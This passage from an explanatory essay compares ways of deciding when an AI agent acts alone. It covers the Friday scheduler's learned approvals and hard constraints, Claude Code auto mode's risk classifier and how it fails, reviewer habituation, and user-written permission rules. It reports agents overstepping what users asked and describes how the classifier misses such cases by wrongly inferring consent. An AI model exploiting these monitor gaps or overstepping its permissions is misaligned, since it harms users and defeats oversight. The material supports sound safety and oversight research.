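Code reviewers show a similar trend, with less sign that they keep paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source programs in 2025. They approved the changes in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, and wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes to the same programs fell over the period.

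The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no measure of its quality. They favor habit as the explanation because comments fell among reviewers whose approval rates rose most but stayed about the same among those whose approval rates were stable.

A learned model has to distinguish a user whose preferences have changed from one who has stopped paying attention. Recent answers are the best evidence of what the user wants if preferences have changed, but the model should rely on the earliest answers if attention has lapsed.

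The usual way to follow changing preferences is to give old answers less weight. Suppose Friday multiplies its counts of past answers by 0.95 before adding each new one. Even an endless run of agreements counts as only 20, which gives a probability of 21/22, or 95.5%. Friday needs 45 agreements in a row to pass 95%, compared with 19 without discounting. If it multiplies by 0.9, the limit is 11/12, or 91.7%, so it never passes 95%. An agent that discounts old answers fast enough to track a user's changing preferences may therefore never become confident enough to act alone when the stakes are high.

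Fading also worsens the problem of habitual approval, because it replaces early answers with later, less careful ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the practitioners surveyed about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. An agent could record how long each prompt was open, how many came before it and whether the user later reversed the action, then give hasty approvals less weight.

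The agent can change too. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The August objections were partly responses to a less capable agent, so they may no longer apply.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. This takes up a second person's time. It also depends on the reviewer being able to judge the decision, and while a colleague can judge whether code works, only Friday's user can tell whether they wanted a meeting cancelled.

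### Limits that Friday could not learn to ignore

Some decisions are too important to depend on a record of approvals. Scerri and colleagues gave Friday's users a tool for writing constraints, which the planner had to obey whatever the expected utility. A user might know, for example, that they always answer when they are in their office at meeting time, but be unable to express this as a probability or a reward. There were four kinds of constraint:

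- A *forbidden state* is a situation that Friday must never reach. Some users forbade meetings at noon, so Friday couldn't move one into their lunch hour.
- A *forbidden action* is something that Friday must not do in a particular state. A user could forbid everything except asking when they were in the office at the time of a meeting.
- A *required state* is one that Friday must be certain to reach eventually, such as one where the other participants know whether to expect the user.
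- A *required action* is one that Friday must be certain to take in a particular state, which it must also be certain to reach.

A constraint can also rule out earlier actions that might lead to a violation. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30 and the user is missing. One rule forbids meetings at noon. Another forbids Friday from cancelling a meeting it has moved or starting it without the user. If Friday delays the meeting by fifteen minutes and the user still hasn't replied by 11:45, when Friday has to decide, it will have no permitted action left, because another delay would move the meeting to noon. The planner therefore forbids that state, and then the delay at 11:30 that could lead to it.

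Neither rule includes 11:30, and the chance of silence may be only 1%, but "forbidden" requires a probability of zero. If the delay is worth 9 points on average and starting without the user is worth 3, the two rules together lose 6 points. A user who wrote both rules for sensible reasons might be surprised by this.

To find such conflicts, Scerri and colleagues extended value iteration to track, for each state, whether a violation could follow, which requirements Friday is certain to meet, and the expected utility. An action is forbidden if any state it might lead to is forbidden. An action meets a future requirement only if every state it might lead to meets that requirement. Friday first avoids violations, then meets as many requirements as it can, and compares expected utilities only among the remaining actions.

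Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy never breaks a forbidding constraint if the planner has not marked the starting state as forbidden. Friday can also detect conflicts between the user's rules and notify the user. But the proof applies only to Friday's model of the world. If the model leaves out the possibility that someone else will move the meeting to noon, the rule can't prevent it. New answers can change the expected utilities, but no number of approvals can make Friday choose a forbidden action.

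### A risk check that is the same for everyone

Claude Code's automated check also sets limits on the agent, but it applies a general standard of risk. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used it by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass decides whether to block them.

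More than twenty default rules cover actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs. The user can authorize some of these actions with a clear instruction. Anthropic has since added fixed prohibitions on actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, which the check is designed never to approve. The user can take these actions only by leaving the automatic mode or running the command personally.

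This check applies the same instructions for judging risk and consent to everyone, rather than modeling one user's preferences. Users can edit its lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, but someone has to write those changes. Moving a meeting with the division director is harmless and easy to reverse, so the check gives no grounds for stopping Friday from doing it, even though the user wants to handle the director personally.

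In an early evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. More cases are hard to collect, because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. A general risk check can therefore misread approvals much as a learned preference model can.

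When the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. Stopping is safe for most programming tasks. Manual approval is a weaker fallback because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, though a user who has seen few prompts that day may read these more carefully.

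Unlike Friday's planner, the check evaluates each action as the agent proposes it, so it doesn't rule out a harmless action because of where it might lead. It also comes with no proof. But it can detect dangers that no user thought to describe in advance, and an agent with access to someone's files and email is likely to need that ability.

### When the rule is to ask

The value of a rule that makes the agent ask depends on how well the user answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the ten that a model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow",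 "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed everything and 54% for those who saw flagged actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but their "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to them for a decision, and they approved 133. Having written rules may have made them feel protected. The difference between the rule-writers and the group that saw flagged actions was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and assignment to groups wasn't entirely random because the researcher recruited some of the rule-writers later.

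A narrower rule is to ask only about sensitive steps. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. Each provided personal information, including things they wanted to keep private, and an agent then spoke for them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. The agent asked before every message, only before messages that a separate model classified as sensitive, or never.

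People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages felt more in control than those who had to approve every message. They were also slightly better at recognizing whether the agent had revealed something private (68%, compared with 62% for those who approved every message and 58% for those whose agent never asked). With about 150 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

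The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 of about 377 sensitive ones. An agent that asks only when the detector raises an alarm would send those 61 without asking. Asking less often also doesn't reliably make people more careful. In the simulated day, people who saw only flagged actions approved 46% of the unrequested ones, compared with 40% for people who saw every action.
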